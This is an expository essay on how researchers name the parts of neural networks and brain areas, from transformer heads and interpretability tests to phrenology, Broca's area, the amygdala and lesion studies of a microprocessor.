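# Naming the parts of neural networks after organs, jobs and institutions

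## How the parts of a network get their names, and what a name claims

A neural network is a computer program that consists mostly of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers over many examples until the program's outputs are close to the right ones. Nobody writes down the steps a trained language model takes to produce its next word, so researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability work them out by examining the network. They divide it into components, test what each one does, and name many of them. Some names come from anatomy ("neuron", "lobe"), others from human work and mental life ("attention", "expert", "name mover"), and a few from organisations ("standing committee", "society").

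Such names make results easier to read. They also remind readers of what they already know about brains, workers and committees, and experimenters haven't checked whether most of it applies to the network. Whether these associations affect researchers' conclusions, and what happens to a name when evidence counts against it, depends on what the components are and what tests can show about them.

### The parts of a transformer

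Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A short prompt can show the parts at work. Given "The pen is in box A and the cup is in box B. Box A contains the", a competent model gives a high probability to "pen" as the next word. The prompt is a variant of those in an entity-tracking task that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) re-examines.

The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector x to compute two more, a from its attention heads and m from its neurons, and adds them to x to get x + a + m. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final "the" into probabilities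 for the next token.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. For the final "the", it gives that position and every earlier one a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then multiplies a vector from each position by that position's weight, sums the results and adds the total to the stream at "the". If "pen" has a weight of 0.9, nearly everything the head adds there comes from "pen".

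A neuron uses only the vector at a single position. It multiplies the numbers in that vector by its own weights, adds the products, and passes the total through a simple function that in most designs turns negative totals into zero or nearly zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, sets how much of one fixed vector the neuron adds to the stream.

Designers build heads, neurons and layers into a network, but not directions. A direction is a vector v in the same space as the stream's vector x, and the product x · v measures how much of x lies along v. A researcher might search for a direction for which x · v is high whenever the text is about a pen, regardless of what individual neurons do.

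The choice among these units affects what a researcher can learn. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that studying single neurons reveals little about a network that stores information in directions spread over many of them. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) trace the early interest in single neurons to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the individual nerve cell as the unit of function. Researchers borrowed this approach along with the word "neuron", but it proved difficult to apply because many artificial neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Attention heads have the same problem, and Sharkey and colleagues think that whole layers are too coarse a unit.

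Even "feature", the general word for a meaningful unit, has no settled meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses: a neuron, a direction, an element in a dictionary of directions learned by a second network, and a node in a circuit (a group of components that together produce some behaviour). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes two further senses, which apply across all four uses. A "pen feature" can mean the vehicle, which is the thing in the network that carries the information, or the content, which is pens. Finding a vehicle that responds to pens does not fully establish its content, because it might also respond to pencils and cigarettes.

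### Three tests of what a part does

Ablation removes a component, such as a head, by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. The researcher then runs the sentence again. If the probability of "pen" falls from 0.8 to 0.2 without head 6 of layer 14, the answer depends on something that head supplies. The head might supply the word "pen" or only the information that a noun comes next, and either could explain the fall. A small fall is ambiguous too, because another head may supply the same thing.

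Probing tests whether a component's activity contains particular information. The researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on that activity. Here the researcher would write several thousand box sentences with different objects, record the residual stream at the final "the", and train the probe to identify the right object. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the information is present, but later layers may not use it. The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, recount that many badly controlled probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones.

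Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run into another. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) teaches it as a way to verify causally that an internal algorithm produces a behaviour. A second prompt swaps the objects: "The cup is in box A and the pen is in box B. Box A contains the". The model now answers "cup". The researcher takes the output of head 6 from this run, inserts it into the original run and checks whether the answer changes from "pen" to "cup".

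A third prompt keeps each object in its box but reverses the order of the clauses: "The cup is in box B and the pen is in box A. Box A contains the". The answer is still "pen", but the relevant clause now comes second. Together, the two patches distinguish two explanations of what the head does, which ablation would not distinguish.

| What the head's output carries | Patch from the run that swaps the objects | Patch from the run that reverses the clauses |
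|---|---|---|
| The object itself | "pen" changes to "cup" | "pen" stays |
| The place of the right clause, first or second | "pen" stays | "pen" changes to "cup" |

In the lower row, later components use the head's output to look up an object, so a patch that carries "second clause" into the original sentence makes them look up the cup. Both kinds of head help retrieve the content of a box, and a researcher could call either a "fetcher" without noticing that they do different things.

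The three tests support different claims, and researchers do not always respect the difference. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of the word "mechanistic". The narrowest covers only research that establishes causes inside the network, which would exclude a probe on its own. The broadest covers all AI interpretability research, including work that never looks for a mechanism. The field's name has therefore moved away from its original technical meaning.

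### Who gives the name, and where it comes from

Designers named some components before anyone had trained a network that contained them. They called the weighted sum described above "attention" and each of the parallel sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model an "expert". Researchers named other components later, after looking inside trained networks. A "name mover" head copies a person's name to the end of a sentence, and a "value fetcher" head retrieves the object in prompts like the one about the boxes.

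Evidence bears on the two groups of names in different ways. An attention head computes its weighted sum whatever training has done to it, so no experiment can show that it fails to do "attention" in the designers' sense. An experiment can only show that the sum lacks some property of human attention. "Value fetcher", by contrast, states an empirical finding, which later experiments may contradict. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reports that two automated research systems repeated the analysis and identified several heads in the "value fetcher" group whose behaviour did not consistently match the published description.

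Language models now write many of the names. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes how a researcher gives a model data on when a component activates and asks for an explanation in plain language. The result can be a label like "references to pigeons and airborne topics", which appears in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026). That study found many features whose automatic labels matched neither the text that activated them nor the effect of turning them up. It also warns that the features in well-known demonstrations may not be typical of the rest.

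Researchers can also choose a name before they find the component it refers to. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between starting with a component and asking what role it plays, and starting with a role and looking for a component that fills it. The second method starts with a concept such as "truthfulness", and a probe will often find something that correlates with it. The name then comes from the concept the researchers were looking for, rather than from what the component was found to do.

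Labels also differ in where they come from. An organ label, such as "language network", comes from the brain or body and suggests a bounded place with its own function. A role label comes from a human job, faculty or activity and suggests a task that the component performs wherever the task comes up. An institutional label comes from a group or organisation and suggests members who divide the work and perhaps consult one another. A researcher could call the heads that retrieve "pen" a retrieval area, a set of fetchers or a retrieval committee. The choice would affect what else a reader expects of the heads, but not the result of any ablation or patch.

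### The programmer who wrote UNDERSTAND

The best-known objection to such names predates the transformer by four decades. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) criticised his colleagues for using "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a part of a program can do.

McDermott's example is a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. The program was meant to show that some piece of code could do part of what understanding involves. But the name makes the printed program appear to contain understanding already, so the researcher has assumed what he set out to show. McDermott adds that such a researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself", in a passage that Mitchell (2021) quotes at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*.

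The remedy is to rename the loop G0034 and then try to convince someone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. Anything still convincing about the claim must come from the code. McDermott ran the same test on semantic networks, diagrams in which a program stores facts as links between words. One such diagram recorded that happiness is a state of mind. With STATE-OF-MIND renamed G1073, it records only that HAPPINESS is a G1073, which looks much less like knowledge. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, goes further and replaces every word, so that nobody could tell whether the program's author had meant happiness or hamburgers.

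McDermott's charge applies less at first to trained networks, because their components start with meaningless names. "Layer 14, head 6" is as empty as G0034, and a researcher who later calls that head a value fetcher has usually run some tests first. The label is then a conclusion, whereas UNDERSTAND was a premise. But the label can become a premise in the next paper, when somebody explains a new behaviour by pointing to "the fetcher heads" without repeating the tests. The renaming test is therefore still worth running on that second paper. A claim like "Patching layer 14, head 6 changed the answer in box sentences" passes the test, but "The model fetches the fact it needs" does not.

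Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applies the same criticism to the way companies talk about their systems and to the names of benchmarks. An IBM executive said that the Watson program could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. Researchers called one test the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and when programs beat the human scores on tests of this kind, headlines said that machines had outdone people at understanding language. According to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report that covers a talk by Mitchell, people find it natural to say that a program "reads" when it extracts information from texts, and before long they find it natural to believe that it does something close to human reading.

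Mitchell considers the reply that experts use these words as shorthand and know better. She answers that the shorthand misleads the public and can also unconsciously shape how experts think. The headlines support the claim about the public fairly well. For the claim about experts she offers quotations from researchers, but it would take an experiment to show whether the word altered the belief or merely expressed it.

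Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, made a similar complaint about papers of their time. They use "suggestive definition" to mean a new technical term whose everyday meaning brings in connotations nobody has argued for. Their examples include techniques called "curiosity" and "fear", and components called "thought vectors" and the "consciousness prior". They also discuss what Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which pack several meanings together. His examples include "attention".

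Their most useful point for the history of labels is that once a suggestive word has a technical meaning, every later author confuses some readers, whether by keeping the word or by replacing it. A bad label can therefore outlast the evidence against it just because changing it is a nuisance. They picked their own examples, which show that the habit exists but not how common or harmful it is.

### The case for borrowed names

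Lipton and Steinhardt accept such language if it is properly qualified, since a comparison can record a fruitful source of inspiration. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, for keeping its comparison with sexual reproduction in a separate section on motivation.

The philosopher Mary Hesse gave a stronger defence in her 1963 book *Models and Analogies in Science*. Her main example compares a gas to a crowd of billiard balls. The properties that gas molecules share with the balls, such as motion and collision, make up the positive analogy. Properties that belong only to the balls, such as colour, make up the negative analogy. Hesse called the remaining properties, which the molecules are not yet known to have or lack, the neutral analogy. Scientists get new predictions only from this third group.

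Her division also applies to the "fetcher". In the positive analogy, information about the pen starts at one position and ends up at another. In the negative analogy, a person who fetches a pen takes it away from where it was, while the head leaves the stream at "pen" unchanged. In the neutral analogy, a person who fetches things responds to an order, and the head may or may not do something similar. A researcher can change "Box A contains the" to "Box B contains the" to test whether the head's output depends on which box the last sentence mentions. The name "layer 14, head 6" would not have suggested that experiment. A name like G0034 works well for checking a claim, but it doesn't help a researcher think of the next one to check.

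This defence works only if somebody runs the experiment. Until then an untested property remains neutral, and a reader who meets the word "fetcher" cannot tell which of the properties it suggests are positive and which are still neutral. The defence is also limited because human names suggest human methods, which a network may not use. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might do such sums by carrying digits, but a search for the component that "carries the one" would have found nothing, because the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

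The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, offers another defence of the comparisons. Critics of borrowed names usually worry about anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits on too little evidence. Students of animal behaviour have guarded against it for more than a century, but Buckner argues that they were slower to notice the opposite mistakes. One is to assume that an ability must take its human form, for example that only animals that navigate by sight can have mental maps, when bats might build theirs from echoes. A worse one, which Buckner calls anthropofabulation, is to measure the animal or machine against a flattering picture of human ability drawn from introspection or tradition. For example, in some experiments comparing children with chimpanzees, the children sat on a caregiver's lap while the chimpanzees faced strangers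 behind Plexiglas, and sceptics treated this difference as trivial.

Buckner's main example for machines is learning from few examples. Critics say that a child learns from one encounter what a network learns from thousands. Buckner replies that ten minutes with a new toy might fairly count as tens of thousands of training examples, because each view of the toy is a separate example and the brain replays them during sleep. This estimate is loose, although the child plainly gets more than one example. At the ten to twelve images per second that he gives for human vision, ten minutes provide only 6,000 to 7,200 views, so the replays have to supply much of the rest.

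Buckner writes about whole systems and their scores, and only part of his argument applies to the names of components. The part that applies is that anyone who rejects "attention" or "memory" as a label because the real thing is richer should explain what the real thing is, based on psychology rather than on how remembering feels. The person who chose the label still has McDermott's burden. If human memory turns out to be patchier than people suppose, a component matches the word somewhat better, but someone still has to measure the match.

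### Four questions for any name

The objections to a name and the defences of it both depend on how far the name goes beyond what was measured. This varies from case to case, and four questions help to determine it.

1. What did the researchers measure?
2. What does the name add to the measurement?
3. What did later tests find?
4. What became of the name?

Researchers usually answer the last question by keeping the name, narrowing it to the inputs on which it holds, replacing it, or splitting it when it turns out to cover two kinds of component, as "fetcher" would in the patching table.

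Even a plain label with nothing human in it can overstate what a part does. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, researchers had described head 6 of layer 2 as a "previous-token head", one that gives its largest weight to the token just before the current one. The description came from work on a single sentence-completion task, but the name mentions no task and so implies that the head does this in general. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* checked 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token had the highest weight in only 42% of cases. Chance would give far less in all but very short passages, so the tendency is real, but it is less consistent than the name implies. The study asks whether the head should keep its label and does not propose another.

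## Brain areas named for a single function

For more than two hundred years, anatomists and physicians have named parts of the brain after the one thing each part seemed to do. Some of the organs they named never existed. Others are real but do more than their names suggest, or something slightly different.

### Gall's organs of character

According to *A historical perspective on the neurobiology of speech and language*, until the end of the eighteenth century scientists thought the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, was a single organ that took part in everything from mathematics to walking. Franz Joseph Gall, a physician in Vienna, thought that each part of it had a speciality. He divided the cortex into 27 areas, and his pupil Johannes Spurzheim later raised the number to 37. *From the Idea to Its Realization* lists memory, a sense of the size of objects, parental love,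 religious belief and benevolence among the faculties. Gall supposed that a strong faculty had a large organ, which pushed out the skull above it, so that a trained person could judge character by feeling the bumps. This practice became known as phrenology.

Phrenologists chose whose heads to measure based on reputation. To find the "Organ of Amativeness", the supposed source of sexual feeling, they felt the heads of "emotional" young women and recent widows. To find the "Organ of Combativeness", they looked for flat places on the scalps of "Hindoos and Ceylonese", whom they believed to be peaceable. *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology*, which gives these examples, calls the method dubious even by the standards of its time. Phrenologists started with a label drawn from a stereotype about a group of people, then looked for a matching feature on the head. This procedure could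 not have shown that combativeness was not a single faculty, or that it had no particular place in the brain.

In 1998, electrical stimulation of a brain area close to Gall's bump for mirth reportedly made a patient laugh. The same evaluation describes the match as most likely an accident, which is plausible because Gall placed 27 organs, so one could land near a related area by chance.

The French physiologist Pierre Flourens tested the idea by ablation, removing parts of the brains of living rabbits and pigeons and watching what the animals could no longer do. If Gall was right, losing one piece of cortex should have abolished one faculty and spared the rest. Flourens reported instead that the faculties weakened together as he cut away more, which suggested that they were spread over the whole cortex.

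Gall placed the reproductive instinct in the cerebellum, the structure below the back of the cortex. *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum as the Organ for the Reproductive* recounts how he defended that claim. His defence was much better than his own method. He asked how anyone could remove one part of the brain without disturbing its neighbours, and how an animal without a cerebellum could live long enough to show whether the instinct had gone. He also argued that a part might have a general function in keeping the animal alive as well as a special one, and that when an animal loses an ability after damage, nobody can conclude that the damaged part alone was responsible for it.

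Most of this is still sound advice for anyone who runs an ablation. But Gall added that an experimenter must already know the special functions before drawing conclusions about where they are. He believed he had learned them from skulls, so by that rule no lesion could have counted as evidence against him.

*The Pseudoscience of Phrenology* says that phrenology's academic standing collapsed in the 1840s, though it kept its supporters for some time. In 1846 the reviewers of *Phrenology Examined*, the English translation of Flourens's attack, declared themselves phrenologists and promised to renounce the doctrine if he proved it unsound. The organs of character and the reading of skulls disappeared, but Gall's more general idea, that different mental functions depend on different parts of the brain, survived, and the next generation of physicians tested it on patients.

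### Broca's area

In 1839 a thirty-year-old Frenchman named Louis Victor Leborgne suddenly lost the ability to speak and entered the Bicêtre Hospital in Paris, where he remained for 21 years. He could say little except "tan", although he seemed to understand speech. His right side later became paralysed, and in 1861 gangrene in his leg brought him to Paul Broca's surgical ward. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* describes the timing as important because Broca had just come from a meeting at which Ernest Auburtin defended Gall's older view that speech depends on the frontal lobe. Leborgne soon died, and at the autopsy Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe.

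A single patient could not establish much, and Broca kept collecting cases. He reported ten more in 1863 and summed up his conclusions in an 1865 paper on the site of the faculty of articulate speech. About a decade later, the neurologist David Ferrier wrote that thousands of cases had confirmed them. *Language and language disorders* also covers Carl Wernicke, who in 1874 described language disorders in patients whose damage lay outside Broca's region. "Wernicke's area" had even less evidence behind it at first. The idea came from a single patient, a woman of 75 who understood so little that some people thought she was deaf.

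The measurements linked lost speech with damage in roughly the same place, but they did not show that this place produces speech, or that it does so alone. Broca's former intern Pierre Marie denied that the left frontal convolution had any role in speech. He attributed the loss of speech to damage to Wernicke's region together with structures deep in the brain. His opponent Dejerine defended Broca but admitted that other regions and the white matter beneath the cortex (the fibres that connect its parts) also contributed. *An Atypical Presentation of Motor Aphasia* summarises the dispute and treats it as unresolved.

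Broca preserved Leborgne's brain whole instead of slicing it, so he saw only the surface. In 2007 Nina Dronkers and colleagues published magnetic resonance scans of it and of the brain of Lelong, another of Broca's early patients. In both, the damage ran far deeper than Broca could have known and reached fibre tracts that connect the front of the brain with regions further back. The scans also showed that the region Broca had singled out doesn't exactly match what anatomists now call Broca's area. Leborgne's case, which led to the area's name, therefore can't show that damage to this piece of cortex alone is enough to take away speech, because much other tissue in his brain was damaged too.

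Broca described the area now named after him as a centre for producing speech. Later work by Caramazza, Zurif and others linked it to grammar, including the grammar of sentences that a patient only hears. *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* calls that finding extremely robust but reports no agreement on its meaning. Some researchers think the area specialises in syntax. Others propose that it carries out general operations that language needs, such as working memory, hierarchical planning or choosing among competing alternatives.

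*Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area* (Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher, 2012) found that both camps had evidence because they were describing different parts of Broca's area. The researchers used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. They analysed each person's brain separately because the exact position of a small region differs from person to person, so averaging over many brains blurs neighbouring regions into one. In individual brains, one set of subregions responded quite specifically to language, while another set surrounding it took part in a wide range of tasks.

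Fedorenko and Blank (2020), in *Broca's Area Is Not a Natural Kind*, used the result to propose that researchers restate claims about Broca's area in terms of its two known subregions and others still to be found. One subregion belongs to what they call the language network, which responds more strongly to sentences than to lists of unconnected words. The other belongs to the multiple-demand network, which responds to many kinds of difficult task but lacks this preference for sentences. If researchers use only the name "Broca's area", two laboratories can disagree for years about its function without noticing that they measured different subregions.

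Broca's area is the clearest example of a split in the history of brain labels. It is named after a surgeon rather than a function, so by McDermott's renaming test the name ought to be nearly as harmless as G0034. It still misled people, because giving a region a single name suggests that the region is a single thing. A meaningless label keeps researchers from assuming what a part does, but they can still draw the part's borders in the wrong place.

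Broca's area may be divided further. *Broca's Region* mapped the receptors for chemical messengers across this cortex and divided it into many smaller areas, some of which fitted nowhere in the standard numbered map of the brain. It also reports that researchers have no settled rule for when to call a unit an "area" or a "subarea". The chemical and functional maps measure different properties, and their borders need not match.

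Fedorenko told MIT News that "perhaps we shouldn't even be talking about 'Broca's area'", but researchers still use the name. *Revisiting a 150-year-old conundrum on the role of Broca's area in language* (Ivanova, Riès and Llorens, 2025) introduced a collection of papers on the area's role in language, in recovery from damage and in cognitive control. The name is still useful for identifying a location in the left frontal lobe, though it is poorly suited to describing what that part of the brain does.

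### The amygdala and the word "fear"

The amygdala, a small almond-shaped structure deep in the brain, is known as the "fear centre" largely because of a procedure that psychologists have called "fear conditioning" for decades. An experimenter plays a tone to a rat and then gives it a mild electric shock. Soon the tone alone makes the rat freeze and changes its heart rate, breathing and stress hormone levels.

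The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who spent much of his career tracing the cells behind this learning, describes the circuit in *Coming to terms with fear* (2014). Signals from the tone and the shock both reach the lateral nucleus, one part of the amygdala, where the tone at first has little effect. When the tone excites the cells weakly at the same moment as the shock excites them strongly, the synapses that carry the tone grow stronger. The tone can then activate the lateral nucleus without the shock. Activity spreads from there to the central nucleus, another part of the amygdala, whose outgoing connections produce the freezing and the bodily changes.

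Every step in that account is measurable, and none requires the rat to feel anything. LeDoux says that he and others made "a mistake" when they called the circuit the fear system, because most people assume that a fear system exists to produce the feeling of fear.

His best evidence that the two can occur separately comes from people, who can report what they feel. Damage to the human amygdala disrupts the conditioned response but leaves the conscious memory of the training intact, so the patient can say that the tone came before the shock but shows no bodily reaction to the tone. Damage to the hippocampus, a neighbouring structure needed for memory of events, has the opposite effect. In healthy people, threatening pictures shown too briefly to notice can activate the amygdala and change the body's state, yet the people report no particular feeling even when asked to look for one. Some people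 blinded by damage to the visual cortex also react physically to threats they are not aware of seeing.

The word "fear" came to have both meanings after the behaviourists of the early twentieth century removed consciousness from psychology but kept the word. Edward Tolman treated fear as an "intervening variable", a summary of the relation between a threat and the behaviour that follows, and made no further claim about what went on inside the animal. O. Hobart Mowrer, by contrast, wrote that consciously experienced fear had to be present to cause the behaviour. Others agreed with Tolman in principle but still wrote of "the frightened rat". LeDoux e-mailed several veterans of the field to ask what they had meant. Robert Rescorla, Bruce Overmier, Donald Levis and Michael Fanselow all replied that they had defined "fear" by observable events and had not meant a conscious feeling.

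Their replies bear on a defence of borrowed words that Mitchell considered, which is that experts use them as shorthand and know not to take them literally. Four of the experts apparently did know this, at least as they remembered it decades later. LeDoux thinks the shorthand still misled later readers, including scientists, because they did not know the history and took the word in its ordinary sense. His evidence is that researchers and journalists were surprised by a finding about patients who had no working amygdala.

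Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013), in *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, asked three patients with damage to both amygdalae to inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which causes a sensation of suffocation. All three had panic attacks. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) reports that they gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks. Afterwards they described the sensations as completely new to them. John Wemmie, one of the researchers, had expected such patients to stay calm, because he had shown in 2009 that the mouse amygdala detects carbon dioxide directly and produces fear in response. His expectation was therefore based on an experiment as well as on the label "fear center". Scientific American's *Humans Can Feel Terror Even If They Lack Brain's "Fear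 Center"* presented the result as the end of a long-standing assumption in neuroscience.

Feinstein and colleagues concluded that fear and panic do not require the amygdala, and they distinguished threats in the outside world from those that arise inside the body. LeDoux, discussing a woman with amygdala damage, argues that her fear is surprising only to someone who believed that fearful feelings come from the amygdala.

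The carbon dioxide experiment only partly supports LeDoux. Besides feeling fear, the patients gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to escape. LeDoux wants to separate such bodily and behavioural responses from the feeling and attribute them to the defensive circuit. Some part of the brain other than the amygdala must have detected the danger and triggered them. If "fear centre" overstates the amygdala's role, so does "threat detector", unless the writer specifies which threats.

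LeDoux proposed replacing "fear conditioning" with talk of detecting and responding to threats, and keeping "fear" for the conscious feeling. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) goes further, describing a "defensive survival circuit" that humans inherited from very distant ancestors and attributing fear itself to the cortex. A great deal of animal evidence supports the circuit. Attributing fear to the cortex is his own theory of emotion, and a scientist could accept the new vocabulary without it.

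Other researchers adopted the proposal unevenly. *The risks of unconcern* reports that people who study threat in rodents now tend to avoid words like "anxiety" and "fear", partly so that they don't treat an unobserved feeling as the cause of behaviour. But Silva, Gross and Gräff (2016), in *The neural circuits of innate fear*, kept "fear" for the whole system in rodents two years after LeDoux's article. They divided it into a detection unit, an integration unit and an output unit, so the names of the parts describe operations rather than emotions. Adolphs (2013), in *The Biology of Fear*, found no consensus among fear researchers on what the word refers to or whether it properly applies to animals.

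### From an active area back to a mental state

A label such as "fear centre" can also lead researchers to infer an emotion from brain activity. The amygdala reliably becomes active when people in a scanner see pictures of frightened faces. A researcher who later sees an active amygdala in an experiment on advertising or politics may then conclude that the participants were afraid. But learning, surprise and attention activate the amygdala too, as *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* points out. In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack made this kind of reasoning notorious as "reverse inference", in which a researcher concludes that a mental process took place because an area linked with it was active.

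Bayes' rule shows how much the inference is worth. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* writes COG for the mental process and ACT for the activity of the area:

P(COG | ACT) = P(ACT | COG) × P(COG) / P(ACT)

The left side is the probability that the process took place given that the area was active, which is what the researcher wants to know. Brain-mapping experiments usually supply only the first term on the right, the probability of activity given the process. The calculation also requires P(COG), how likely the process was before anyone looked at the scan, and P(ACT), how often the area is active for any reason.

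Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory runs 1,000 scanning sessions and the participant is afraid in 200 of them. The amygdala is active in 80% of the fearful sessions and 30% of the others.

- Fearful sessions with an active amygdala: 0.8 × 200 = 160
- Other sessions with an active amygdala: 0.3 × 800 = 240
- Probability of fear, given an active amygdala: 160 / (160 + 240) = 0.4

The activity doubles the probability that the participant is afraid, from 20% to 40%, so it is evidence of fear. But the participant is still more likely not to be afraid, even though the amygdala responds to fear 80% of the time. A researcher who thinks of the area as the fear centre remembers that figure but forgets that the amygdala is also active 30% of the time when there is no fear.

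The probability of fear is low mainly because the amygdala is also active in 30% of the other sessions. If it were active in only 5% of them, there would be 40 such sessions instead of 240, and the probability of fear would rise to 160 / 200, or 80%. The starting probability also matters. In an experiment designed so that half the participants are afraid, the original rates give 400 / (400 + 150), about 73%. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* notes for this reason that P(COG) always depends on the task, so no single calculation can establish what activity in an area means for every task.

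The same arithmetic explains part of the benefit of Fedorenko and Blank's split. Many tasks that don't involve language activate Broca's area when it is treated as one region, so activity there is weak evidence of language processing. Excluding the part that belongs to the multiple-demand network makes activity in the rest much stronger evidence.

The anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, shows how such an inference can spread. Early experiments found that it responded to conflict between competing answers. In many papers, researchers then took its activity as a sign that a task involved conflict. A very wide range of tasks activates the area, so they had many chances to make this inference. Later work showed that physical or mental effort activates it even without conflict. *When fixing problems kills personal development* presents this as the classic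 failure, but also criticizes some researchers for taking Poldrack to mean that every reverse inference is invalid. The calculation above supports this criticism, since it shows that the inference comes in degrees and that a selective enough area can support a strong one.

Researchers can also estimate how well activity in a brain area predicts a mental process, which is the inference people want to make. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* does this by pooling scans from many studies and tasks. If an area is active during almost every task, its activity is weak evidence for any one process. The estimates are limited by the range of tasks in the studies. Even better estimates would not establish what the area contributes, because activity that predicts fear perfectly might still be a by-product of fear.

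### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Lesion studies should give stronger evidence than correlations because the experimenter intervenes. But nobody can check their conclusions about the brain against a known answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine that people designed and fully understand.

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, a close variant of which ran the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip through a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, including 3,510 transistors, accurately enough for a simulated chip to run real games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were behaviours of an animal. They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay switched on, then started each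 game. If the chip failed to draw the first frame, they counted the behaviour as lost.

| Games that the damage stopped | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Damage to any of the 186 transistors in the third row stops one game and leaves the other two running, which in a patient would look like the loss of a single faculty. Jonas and Kording raise the possibility of a "Donkey Kong transistor" or a "Space Invaders transistor", but they call the finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors implement simple operations, such as parts of an adder, that are not specific to any game.

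A transistor can be necessary for a game without being specific to it. Suppose one transistor helps to carry a digit when the chip adds two large numbers, and that, of three games tested, only Donkey Kong needs such a sum before it draws its first frame. With the transistor stuck, Donkey Kong fails and the other two games start, and this lesion result would be the same on every repetition. But the transistor does the carrying for any program that needs it, so a fourth game or a tax calculator might fail in the same way. Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" implies that its purpose is to run that game, when the experiment shows only that Donkey Kong was the one game of the three that needed it to reach the first frame.

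The details of the test limit the conclusion further. The simulation was too slow to play the games, so a transistor that matters only after the first frame was counted among those that had no effect. A transistor stuck "on" can also send false signals to its neighbours, which may make a game fail even if it never needed that transistor. Gall raised much the same worry about Flourens's experiments, in which cutting one part of the brain could disturb others.

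Other methods gave results that looked just as familiar to a neuroscientist. Some transistors were strongly "tuned" to the brightness of the pixel the chip had last displayed, as some cells in the visual system are tuned to features of an image. Jonas and Kording knew from the design that the five transistors they present as examples had no direct role in setting that brightness. They also tried Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers, the chip's small internal stores, affect the accumulator, which holds results. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, which certainly exists. Nobody could have recognized that omission without checking the results against the design.

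Neuroscientists disagreed about how much this proves. Kording told Live Science, in *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment*, that more than 80,000 people had viewed an early version of the paper and that many loved it and many hated it. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute objected that a brain and a microprocessor are completely different kinds of computer, so nobody should be surprised if they need different methods. He suggested that engineers could try the converse experiment by attaching a logic analyser, which works very well on chips, to a brain. It would fail, he said, because a brain is not a digital chip.

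Jonas and Kording anticipated the objection that brains differ from chips, and they accept part of it. Brains are noisy and parallel, evolution shaped them, and they can reassign work after an injury. They also warn against generalising from a chip. But most of the differences should have made the chip easier to study. The chip has a single type of transistor, it behaves identically every time, and the experimenter can observe and damage any part of it.

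Sejnowski's point is a good reason not to conclude that lesion studies of the brain have failed. Many of them deal with large regions, and a large region may well have a function that a patient's symptoms reveal. But the point does not justify inferring "this part is for this task" from "damage here stops only this task". That inference fails on the chip because the tasks combine many simple operations and several tasks share the same ones, a problem that is not specific to silicon.

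The size of the part matters here. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagined a neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She picks out those that no longer display video and finds that the damage overlaps at the video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video, and labeling it that way would also be correct, because engineers built the card for that job. Brown objects that the neuropsychologist still has no idea how the computer works. Jonas and Kording make nearly the same point about their own system. Destroying the entire graphics chip might roughly isolate its function, but they would not call the result understanding.

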